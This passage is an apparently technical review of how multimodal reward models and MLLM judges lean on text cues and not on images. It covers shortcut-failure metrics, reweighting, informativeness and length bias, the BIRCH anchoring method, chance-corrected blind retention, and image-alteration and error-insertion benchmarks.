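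Length is another clue. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A preference for short answers would help on POVID and hurt on RLHF-V, which may partly explain why the POVID reward model failed on RLHF-V. But when the team balanced the test sets so that the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the text-only reward models lost only a little accuracy on familiar data, so they must have been using other patterns as well.

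### Measuring how much the shortcut matters

High blind accuracy doesn't show what a reward model does when the image is available. To study this, Li and colleagues used the text-only reward model to divide each unfamiliar test set into the pairs it ranked correctly and the pairs it ranked wrongly. They then measured the accuracy of the standard reward model, with images, on each part. Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) is the difference:

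$$\mathrm{SFD} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{pairs the text-only model gets right}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{pairs the text-only model gets wrong})$$

SFD would be close to zero if the standard reward model's mistakes were unrelated to the text-only model's mistakes. It averaged 39.5 points over the six unfamiliar combinations, with a range of 14.2 to 57.5. So the standard reward model, despite having the image, tended to fail on the same pairs as the text-only model.

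Part of this gap probably has other causes. Some pairs have wrong labels or are hard for any model, and both reward models would get those wrong whether or not they shared a shortcut. SFD can't distinguish these pairs from the ones both models got wrong because of the wording.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The team's remedy changes how much each training pair counts. Two copies of the same MLLM train side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the copy with images and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss of the text-only copy. The pair's weight, which Li and colleagues call the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, is the text-only copy's share of the total:

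$$\mathrm{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

The copy with images then trains on $\mathrm{SFC} \cdot \mathcal{L}$ instead of $\mathcal{L}$. The algorithm treats the weight as a constant at each step, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the weight.

For example, suppose the copy with images gives both answers the same score, which makes its loss 0.69. If the text-only copy prefers the wrong answer by 2 points, its loss is 2.13 and the pair gets a weight of 2.13 / (0.69 + 2.13) = 0.76. If the text-only copy prefers the right answer by 2 points, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is only 0.16. Pairs whose wording reveals the right answer therefore influence training much less. After training, the developer discards the text-only copy, so the finished reward model needs no more compute to run than a standard one.

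Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss is expected when a reward model gives up a shortcut that works on familiar data. SFD fell in all six unfamiliar combinations. Reweighting the training data doesn't correct test labels or make test pairs easier, so this drop suggests that the shortcut had caused at least part of the original gap. The method also improved smaller versions of the MLLM, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion.

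The reweighted reward models were also better at choosing answers. In a best-of-N test, each reward model picked one of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B to each question, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without any selection. Selection by the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Reweighting improved the results for all three training sets on all three benchmarks tested, although some gains were small. Using GPT-4o as the grader is a weakness, because it also relies heavily on text when it judges answers about images.

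### Prompted judges and the image reliance score

The evidence about GPT-4o comes from Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. They studied MLLMs that had received only a prompt telling them how to judge, so a shortcut learned from one set of preference pairs is a less obvious explanation. Their image reliance score (IRS) is the accuracy that a judge gains from having the image:

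$$\mathrm{IRS} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

The researchers used MLLM-as-a-Judge, which contains 7,756 pairwise comparisons, and VL-RewardBench. Before testing, they corrected labels they considered wrong, so their figures are not directly comparable with the published results for either benchmark.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without → with image | IRS | VL-RewardBench: without → with image | IRS |
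|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 → 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 → 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 → 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 → 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 → 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 → 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 → 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 → 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 → 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 → 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 → 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 → 56.01 | 1.88 |

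The image never adds more than about 4 points, and two of the judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without it.

### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues attribute the low scores to a preference for informative answers, which add explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one of their examples, the question is what a park is called. The image doesn't show the name, and one answer correctly says so, but the judge chose the other answer, which invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench.

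To measure this preference, the team had GPT-4o read each question with its two answers, without the image, and pick the more informative answer regardless of whether it was correct. On samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched those of human annotators in 91% and 94% of cases. These choices divide a benchmark into easy pairs, in which the more informative answer is also the better one, and misleading pairs, in which it is the worse one. Informativeness bias (IB) is the difference in accuracy:

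$$\mathrm{IB} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{easy}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}$$

For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, IB is 59.0 points. Misleading pairs make up 32% of the benchmark, and its overall accuracy is 66.45%, so the two accuracies must satisfy

$$0.68\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{easy}} + 0.32\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{misleading}} = 66.45, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{easy}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{misleading}} = 59.0.$$

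Solving these gives

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{misleading}} = 66.45 - 0.68 \times 59.0 \approx 26.3, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{easy}} \approx 85.3.$$

On a set with equal numbers of easy and misleading pairs, GPT-4o would score (85.3 + 26.3) / 2 ≈ 55.8%, not far above guessing. Zou and colleagues built such sets by dropping some of the easy pairs and found that judges scored around 55%. A large part of GPT-4o's 66% therefore comes from the more informative answer usually being the correct one in the benchmark.

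The 32% share implies that a judge that always picks the more informative answer would score about 68% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, slightly more than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.6%) scored with the image. GPT-4o would therefore agree with human preferences about as often when asked which answer is more informative, without the image, as when asked which answer is better, with the image. Always picking the more informative answer would score 50% on the balanced set.

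A judge's accuracies on easy and misleading pairs are more useful than the difference between them (IB), because a bad judge can also have a low bias. A coin toss, for example, has none. Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, has an IB of only 29.5 points, half of GPT-4o's, but it gets just 68.6% of easy pairs and 39.1% of misleading pairs right. On a balanced set, its accuracy would be 53.9%, lower than GPT-4o's.

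GPT-4o's figure may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o also sorted the pairs, so any quirk in how it judges informativeness would affect both the sorting and its verdicts. The high agreement with people limits this problem, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which was not used in the sorting, has an IB of 52.9.

### Is it only a preference for length?

More informative answers are usually longer, and researchers already knew that text-only judges favour long answers. Zou and colleagues define length bias as accuracy when the chosen answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter, matching their definition of informativeness bias. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, length bias is 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below their informativeness biases of 59.0 and 40.6.

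As a further check, the team had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding what was already there, without adding information. They kept pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other. Informativeness bias fell, but much of it remained:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: before → after | VL-RewardBench: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
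| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |

Padding answers to similar lengths may overstate the judge's remaining preference for the more informative answer. The padded answer will usually be the less informative one, and padding makes it repetitive, so a judge that penalises repetition would favour the other answer for that reason. Selecting pairs whose original answers had similar lengths would avoid this but leave a smaller test set.

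### Choosing answers the judge can recognise as wrong

Zou and colleagues asked judges the original questions directly to check whether they chose detailed wrong answers simply because they couldn't see the mistakes. In one case, two captions described a cat on a laptop, and the more vivid one wrongly called the laptop silver. Phi-4-multimodal said the laptop was black in its own description, but as a judge it chose the vivid caption and praised its detail. GPT-4o read the heading on a book page correctly, then preferred a longer answer that got the heading wrong.

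These individual examples don't show how common the contradiction is. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted such cases on pairs they built from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. Each pair had a correct answer and a version with equally fluent reasoning but a false visual detail, such as a wrong colour or count. Whenever a judge ranked a pair wrongly, the team checked whether the judge could answer the visual question itself.

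Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked 30.5% of the pairs wrongly, and in 16.4% of all pairs it did so even though it had answered the visual question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained to judge, the figures were 23.5% and 14.1%. Each judge therefore apparently had the visual information it needed in more than half of the pairs it ranked wrongly. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the true share could be lower.

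Park and colleagues also found that judges were right more than 80% of the time when the worse answer contained bad reasoning as well as a false visual detail. Accuracy fell by over 10 points when the false detail was the only fault. So a benchmark whose wrong answers are also badly reasoned will make judges seem better at checking images than they are.

### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

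Zou and colleagues tested whether a judge that can see the mistake when asked directly would do better if it first answered the question and used its own answer as a reference. With GPT-4o, overall accuracy fell. Accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 26.3% to 31.8%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7%. The judge had begun to treat correct details as errors when they were missing from its own short answer. In one example, it rejected a good explanation of some road signs because the reference did not include the signs' locations.

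Their method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the two candidate answers instead:

1. The judge receives the image, the question and both answers, and revises each answer separately. It corrects mistakes, removes claims the image doesn't support and explains each removal. In one example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" because the image doesn't reveal the exact model.
2. It merges the revised answers into one text, called the anchor, which keeps the correct details from both.
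3. In a new call, the judge compares the original answers with each other, using the image and the anchor.

The anchor covers nearly everything the candidates mention, so a correct detail is less likely to look unsupported. A false detail now conflicts with the anchor's text as well as the image, which seems to make it harder for the judge to overlook.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Easy pairs | Misleading pairs | Informativeness bias |
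|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

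These results are for MLLM-as-a-Judge. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised overall accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points, with smaller gains for judges with weaker vision. On a balanced set, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 55.8% to 67.7%, a larger gain than its gain in overall accuracy. The extra call alone doesn't explain the gains, because having the judge caption the image first also takes an extra call and made little difference.

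The main drawback is that judging takes longer. One pair took LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B 7.47 seconds instead of 3.87, which matters in a training run with millions of comparisons. Most of the bias also remains, with GPT-4o still getting fewer than half of the misleading pairs right.

The anchor can also be wrong. In one failure, a chart showed 5,200 million likes and the longer of two answers gave the figure as 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong number into the anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. The prompt for the final comparison describes the anchor as reliable and accurate, so the judge has little reason to check it. In another case, the anchor was correct but the judge still chose the wrong answer, which was more informative.

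### Correcting blind scores for guessing

An IRS of 1 point means something different for a judge that scores 66% than for one that scores 52%, because the second judge has only 2 points above guessing to lose. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use a measure that takes this into account. Their chance-corrected blind retention is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives without the image:

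$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A value of 0 means that the blind model is no more accurate than guessing, and 1 means that removing the image does not lower accuracy.

Correcting for guessing can change the results considerably. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Without images, the model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, so the two benchmarks looked equally easy to answer blind. But guessing alone would score 37.7% on BLINK and 26.0% on MathVerse. Without images, the model kept 27% of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK (95% interval 9% to 45%) and 66% on MathVerse (57% to 74%). It therefore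 needed the images for most of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK, but for much less of it on MathVerse.

Ye and colleagues designed the measure for models that answer questions, but it applies equally well to a judge that chooses between two answers, with $c = 50\%$. For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge,

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{65.46 - 50}{66.45 - 50} = \frac{15.46}{16.45} \approx 0.94.$$

GPT-4o keeps about 94% of its advantage over guessing without the image. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a range of roughly 85% to 103%, if the two runs are treated as independent. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o keeps 71% of its advantage.

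Retention also separates judges with similar image reliance scores. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the image adds 2.8 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 2.9 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but retention is 0.82 for Llama and 0.53 for LLaVA. LLaVA scored close to chance even with the image, so removing it eliminated almost half of LLaVA's small advantage over guessing.

Retention is not meaningful for a judge that scores at or below chance with the image, as both LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-1.6-34B do on VL-RewardBench. It is also unstable just above chance. For a model only 2.6 points above chance, Ye and colleagues measured a retention of −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5.

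### What a high blind score proves

A judge with a high blind score may still use the image when it has one, because the score proves only that something in the text predicts the labels. For example, a judge might choose the answer that says a train has four cars because it counted them correctly in the photograph, then choose the same answer without the photograph because that answer is shorter. Its accuracy would be the same in both runs, even though it used the image in one.

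The image reliance score can also hide changes that cancel out. If $f$ is the share of pairs that a judge gets right only with the image, and $b$ the share it gets right only without, then

$$\mathrm{IRS} = f - b.$$

GPT-4o's score of about 1 point could mean that the image corrected 1% of its verdicts and made none wrong, or that it corrected 12% and made 11% wrong. Reporting $f$ and $b$ separately would distinguish these cases, as long as researchers also ran the judge twice with the image to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

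Some cancelling does seem to occur. Zou and colleagues found that the image helped every judge more on misleading pairs than on easy ones, and that removing it increased informativeness bias by as much as 18.6 points. Suppose removing the image raised GPT-4o's bias by 10 points, from 59 to 69. With a blind accuracy of 65.46%, GPT-4o would then score about 87.5% on easy pairs and 18.5% on misleading pairs without the image. Including the image would raise its accuracy by almost 8 points on misleading pairs and lower it by about 2 on easy ones, but the overall gain would still be 1 point. The overall score is therefore not enough to support Zou and colleagues' description of these judges as "nearly blind".

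The best evidence that judges neglect the image comes from pairs where the text and image disagree. GPT-4o gets only 26% of misleading pairs right with the image available, and the judges that Park and colleagues tested often misranked answers after reading the image correctly. Even this evidence is indirect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the image it received, so researchers have to infer this by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

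Blind scores also depend on whether the model is told that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 both ways. When they didn't tell the model, it often described an imaginary image and answered from that. When they told it there was no image and asked for a best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A developer who uses only the second kind of prompt may underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text.

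The same team trained a small language model with no vision on the text of ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. It beat every multimodal model they compared it with on held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average. This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA gives away many answers, but it doesn't show whether the other models used the X-rays.

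A model may need images during a test even if it didn't learn from them in training. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter MLLM on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a grey rectangle. Its score on problems with real diagrams improved 78% as much as that of a model trained with the real diagrams. A reward model whose score drops sharply in a blind test may therefore have been able to check images before its reward training, so the drop doesn't prove that the training taught it to.

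### Blind tests of newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash can still answer many benchmark questions without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. These figures include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, a ratio of 0.63. Correcting for chance, with four options per question as in the version the paper describes, lowers that ratio to 0.45. The corrected ratio for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.35.

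Asadi and colleagues' data also show that these models use images. They removed every MMMU-Pro question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining 428 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8% with the image and GPT-5.1 scored 67.1%, so the image must have contributed much of those scores.

This filter, called B-Clean, left only a quarter of the questions, but the models may have answered many of the removed questions correctly by luck rather than from clues in the text. Three models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer on $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$ of questions. The problem would be worse for preference pairs, where three guessing judges would remove 87.5% of them. Every blind judge would have got the remaining pairs wrong, so reversing the verdicts of any one of them would give a perfect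 score, an extreme version of the weakness in VL-RewardBench.

Without the image or video, even the strongest models answer few questions correctly when the text gives few clues to the answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models 522 questions that people find easy about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models had to write their own answers instead of picking from a list. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without. It answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts, and most of its correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models correctly answered between 40% and 69% of a set of basic questions with the image and 5–9% without it.

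The question format affects how well a model can score without the image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 94% to 50% when the image was removed. The blind model answered "no" every time, so its chance-corrected retention was zero, even though it kept more than half of its raw accuracy. Covering half of the image in black reduced accuracy only to 88%, so a test that hides only part of the image can underestimate how much a model depends on it.

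In all of these tests, models answered questions, whereas a judge reads two finished answers. The length, detail and confidence of those answers give it extra clues. GPT-6 Astra could therefore still judge largely from text on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where picking the more informative answer is right about two times in three, despite its low blind score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. A blind test of current models as judges, with easy and misleading pairs reported separately, would show how much of GPT-4o's weakness they share.

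## Tests that alter the image, the question or the answer

Besides removing the image, researchers can test a judge by swapping the image for another, deleting the question, inserting a mistake into the answer, or changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the brightness of a photograph. A sound judge lowers its score when a change removes or contradicts the evidence for the answer, and keeps the same score when the change is irrelevant. These tests measure only how much the judge's score changes, so they don't need a human grade for the original answer.

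### Nine alterations

Lee, Park and Im built *MM-JudgeBias* from 1,804 samples, each with a question, an answer and usually an image from one of 29 older datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three candidate questions per image. Twelve annotators picked the best question and rejected it if it could be answered without the image. Three MLLMs of differing ability wrote the answers. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, once with the original input and once after one of nine alterations. Each alteration applies to about 200 samples.

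| Group | Alteration | Sound response | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrality | Replace the image with a black one | Lower score | 0.287 |
| Integrality | Delete the question | Lower score | 0.317 |
| Integrality | Do both | Lower score | 0.547 |
| Congruity | Substitute an unrelated question | Lower score | 0.976 |
| Congruity | Substitute an unrelated image | Lower score | 0.516 |
| Robustness | Add a caption of the image to the question | Same score | 0.856 |
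| Robustness | Add an unrelated image to a text-only task | Same score | 0.905 |
| Robustness | Rotate, flip, recolour or otherwise edit the image | Same score | 0.835 |
| Robustness | Print the question or a keyword on the image | Same score | 0.874 |

The averages cover 26 models, four of them tested both with and without thinking, which means reasoning at length before giving a score. The first five rows use Bias-Deviation (BD) and the last four use Bias-Conformity (BC). If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the alteration,

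$$\mathrm{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right], \qquad \mathrm{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}\right].$$

BD is the drop in the score as a share of the largest possible drop. BC is 1 minus the change in either direction, as a share of the largest possible change. If a score moves from 9 to 8,

$$\mathrm{BD} = \frac{9-8}{9-1} = 0.125, \qquad \mathrm{BC} = 1-\frac{1}{\max(8,1)} = 0.875.$$

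A one-point drop is therefore a poor result when the image was removed, but a fairly good one when only its colours were changed.

A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have a BD of 0 and a BC of 1, for an average of 4/9, or about 0.44, over the nine alterations. The published averages of 0.539 to 0.869 look less impressive beside that. Noise also raises BD, because a rise in the score counts as zero instead of cancelling a fall. Uniformly random scores would give a BD of 0.30, slightly above the average result for a black image. Real judges are much steadier, but a small BD can still be partly noise.

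### Missing and mismatched images

Judges differ enormously when the image is black or wrong:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.958 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |

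Replacing the image with a black one would on average reduce a score of 9 to about 1.7 with Gemini 3 Pro, 3.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.5 with GPT-5.1. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the image moved GPT-5.1's scores by 13% of the largest possible change, only slightly less than the 19% for a black image. Neither general ability nor model size explains these gaps, since o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong reasoning models and the larger LLaVA-Critic did worse than the smaller one on both image tests.

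Every judge did well when the question was unrelated to the answer. A judge can detect that mismatch by comparing two texts, but to detect an unrelated image it must compare the text with the picture. GPT-5.1 always gave the lowest possible score when the question was wrong, but usually kept its score high when the image was wrong.

A judge may also detect a mismatch and disregard it. In one case, the question required adding up figures from a 1970s budget document, which Lee and colleagues replaced with a photograph of elephants. The judge identified the photograph as unrelated, wrote that this did not affect the task, and graded only whether the answer was consistent with itself. A low BD therefore doesn't prove that a judge failed to process the image, because the judge may instead have applied the wrong criteria when grading.

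The scoring scale could be part of the problem, because it gives a judge no way to report that an answer can't be graded. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with "N/A" as an extra option. They left the refusals out of the new averages, which changed little, and concluded that the missing option had not distorted the results. But refusing to grade is a sensible response to missing evidence. With both the image and the question gone, GPT-5 mini refused 87.3% of the time and had a BD of 0.148 on the rest. If a refusal counts as a full drop, its result is

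$$0.873 + 0.127 \times 0.148 \approx 0.89,$$

compared with 0.337 when it had to give a number. The same calculation raises its result for a black image only from 0.11 to 0.20, and for an unrelated image from 0.18 to 0.25. The forced scale thus explains most of GPT-5 mini's failure when everything is missing, but little of its failure when only the image is missing or wrong.

The deleted-question test is harder to interpret. One answer states that a shirt's tag gives its size as medium, so the question is easy to guess. A judge could check that claim against the photograph and reasonably keep its score. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge on black images, had a BD of only 0.278 on this test.

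### Thinking before scoring

Six models were tested in versions with and without thinking. The table shows how the results changed when thinking was on:

| Model | Black image | Unrelated image | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 → 0.680 | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.815 → 0.858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.445 → 0.556 | 0.862 → 0.905 | 0.747 → 0.816 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.278 → 0.291 | 0.818 → 0.809 | 0.706 → 0.757 |
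| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.113 → 0.391 | 0.585 → 0.634 | 0.670 → 0.747 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.237 → 0.293 | 0.648 → 0.476 | 0.678 → 0.713 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.336 → 0.177 | 0.622 → 0.529 | 0.738 → 0.655 |

Thinking improved the overall average for five of the six and made judges more likely to penalise a black image, but it did not reliably help with unrelated images. The Qwen pairs are less informative than the others because their thinking and non-thinking versions are separately trained models. For the smaller Qwen thinking model, the appendix of *MM-JudgeBias* gives 0.214 for unrelated images, not 0.529, which would make the decline much larger.

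Prompts can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues told judges to break the task into criteria and inspect the question, image and answer in turn before giving a score. GPT-5 mini's BD rose from 0.111 to 0.372 for black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for unrelated ones. But its BD for unrelated questions fell from 0.995 to 0.852, and the judge became less stable under harmless changes. Its overall average rose only from 0.612 to 0.645.

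The *MM-JudgeBias* leaderboard lists only the models originally tested. Results for their successors come from other, similar tests.

### Changes that should not matter

A stability test works only if the change is harmless, and some of the image edits in *MM-JudgeBias* may not be. One of them is mirroring, which swaps left and right. An answer that correctly places a station to the left of a train is wrong about the mirrored photograph, so a judge is right to lower the answer's score, but BC treats the lower score as a fault.

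The unrelated images added to text-only tasks are safer, since people checked all 197 and agreed that none was relevant. Lee and colleagues also tried a blank image. For GPT-5 mini, BC was 0.948 with either image, so the presence of any image seems to have caused most of the change. For the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, BC was 0.957 with a blank image and 0.940 with an unrelated one, which suggests that the image's content had some effect too.

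Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, studied this with newer models. Their judges labelled how literally a phrase such as "kick the bucket" was meant in each of 200 sentences. The correct label depended only on the sentence, and the prompt told judges to ignore any image. Across 13 judges, adding an image that matched the phrase's meaning in the sentence changed 20.5% of labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. The figures were 10.0% and 9.1% for GPT-5.2, and 10.9% and 11.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For every judge, deleting the instruction to ignore the image but keeping the image changed fewer labels than adding an image did.

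Agreement with human annotators was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching image and 54.7% with a misleading one. It barely changed because new mistakes and corrections cancelled out. BC compares scores sample by sample, so it would detect these individual changes.

A stable judge is still of little use if it misses edits that make an answer worse. *MAWILE* (2026) measures both stability and sensitivity to such edits in text-only judges. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot tasks, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after 2.8% of harmless edits but detected only 47.4% of edits that made an answer worse. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 62.9% and changed its verdict after 6.0% of harmless edits. It also changed 2.3% of its verdicts when it judged the same item again, which gives an estimate of how much of the 6.0% is noise.

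### Inserting errors into answers and generated images

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) made subtler changes than substituting black or unrelated images, and made them in the output that the judge had to grade. They started with 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an original answer to each question and then an altered version with one kind of error. Gemini 3 Pro Image drew the original images and edited them. In one altered answer, the rainbow sprinkles on cupcakes become chocolate sprinkles, and in one altered image, a vase that should be matte is glossy.

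People reviewed every alteration. The resulting benchmark, FOCUS, has over 4,000 altered outputs. About 3,100 contain errors, which fall into 39 kinds, and the rest contain harmless changes such as paraphrases.

Khan and colleagues used them to compare three ways of judging. In single scoring, an error counts as missed if the original and altered outputs get the same score. In pairwise comparison, the judge misses the error if it doesn't pick the original alone. In reference-guided scoring, the judge has the original as a model answer and misses the error if it gives the altered output full marks. The table shows the percentage of errors missed, first for answers about images and then for generated images:

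| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 32.3 / 46.2 | 44.1 / 53.6 | 41.6 / 53.1 | 40.6 / 54.8 |
| Single score, by aspect | 27.8 / 33.0 | 28.2 / 34.0 | 24.6 / 42.2 | 33.3 / 46.5 |
| Pairwise | 13.1 / 31.5 | 15.7 / 31.8 | 22.8 / 36.1 | 14.3 / 32.8 |
| Pairwise, by aspect | 11.6 / 17.7 | 15.7 / 24.4 | 14.5 / 23.6 | 13.7 / 25.9 |
| With reference | 15.1 / 21.7 | 18.7 / 30.0 | 19.9 / 27.9 | 21.8 / 27.8 |

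"By aspect" means that the judge also rates qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. Pairwise comparison missed the fewest errors, probably because the difference between two outputs makes the mistake easier to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in most pairwise tests, but it wrote the original answers, so a bias toward its own wording may have helped.

The reference-guided results for answers are surprisingly weak, given that the reference differed from the altered answer only by the inserted error. A judge could have found it by comparing the texts, without the image. When Khan and colleagues used a paraphrased reference instead, Gemini's misses rose from 15.1% to 18.8%. For generated images, a correct reference that looked different reduced misses from 21.7% to 16.5%.

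Detection also depended on the type of error. When scoring answers one at a time, judges had most trouble with errors in visual details, such as the wrong object, colour or position, and with errors of interpretation, such as calling a kimono a sari. Comparing answers in pairs greatly reduced both problems. In generated images, judges most often missed violations of physics or common sense, such as a shadow pointing towards the light. Clashes of style or setting were the easiest to detect. When judges were given a reference image, they had particular difficulty with errors in written text.

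A judge can detect some of the errors in answers without the image, such as a self-contradictory description of a bridge as both open and closed. Another 174 of the 1,253 faulty answers are vaguer than the original or leave something out, so a judge that prefers more informative answers would catch them. That preference would hurt the judge on the 83 answers that add an invented detail. Running the judges without images would show how many of their detections depend on the image.

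A bigger problem with the detection figures is that harmless edits also often change the score. Single scoring counts any change in the score as a detection, even an increase. When GPT-5.4 graded answers by aspect, its scores changed for 71.8% of the errors and 71.6% of the harmless edits. Grading by aspect made it more sensitive, but no better at telling errors from harmless edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better with a plain single score, which changed for 67.7% of errors and 56.6% of harmless edits.

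Pairwise comparison has a similar weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred one answer in at least 84% of the harmless pairs, although the prompt allowed a tie. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because many harmless changes began as attempts to insert an error, and reviewers may have missed slight flaws. A policy trained on the unreasonable ones would learn from differences that don't matter. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison by aspect. Their results support using it to catch errors, but not to recognise when two answers are equally good.

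More reasoning improved the scoring of single answers but generally made pairwise comparison worse, with low or medium reasoning settings giving the best results. In *MM-JudgeBias*, thinking helped most models notice that evidence was missing, which is much easier than finding one wrong detail.

### What a change in score can prove

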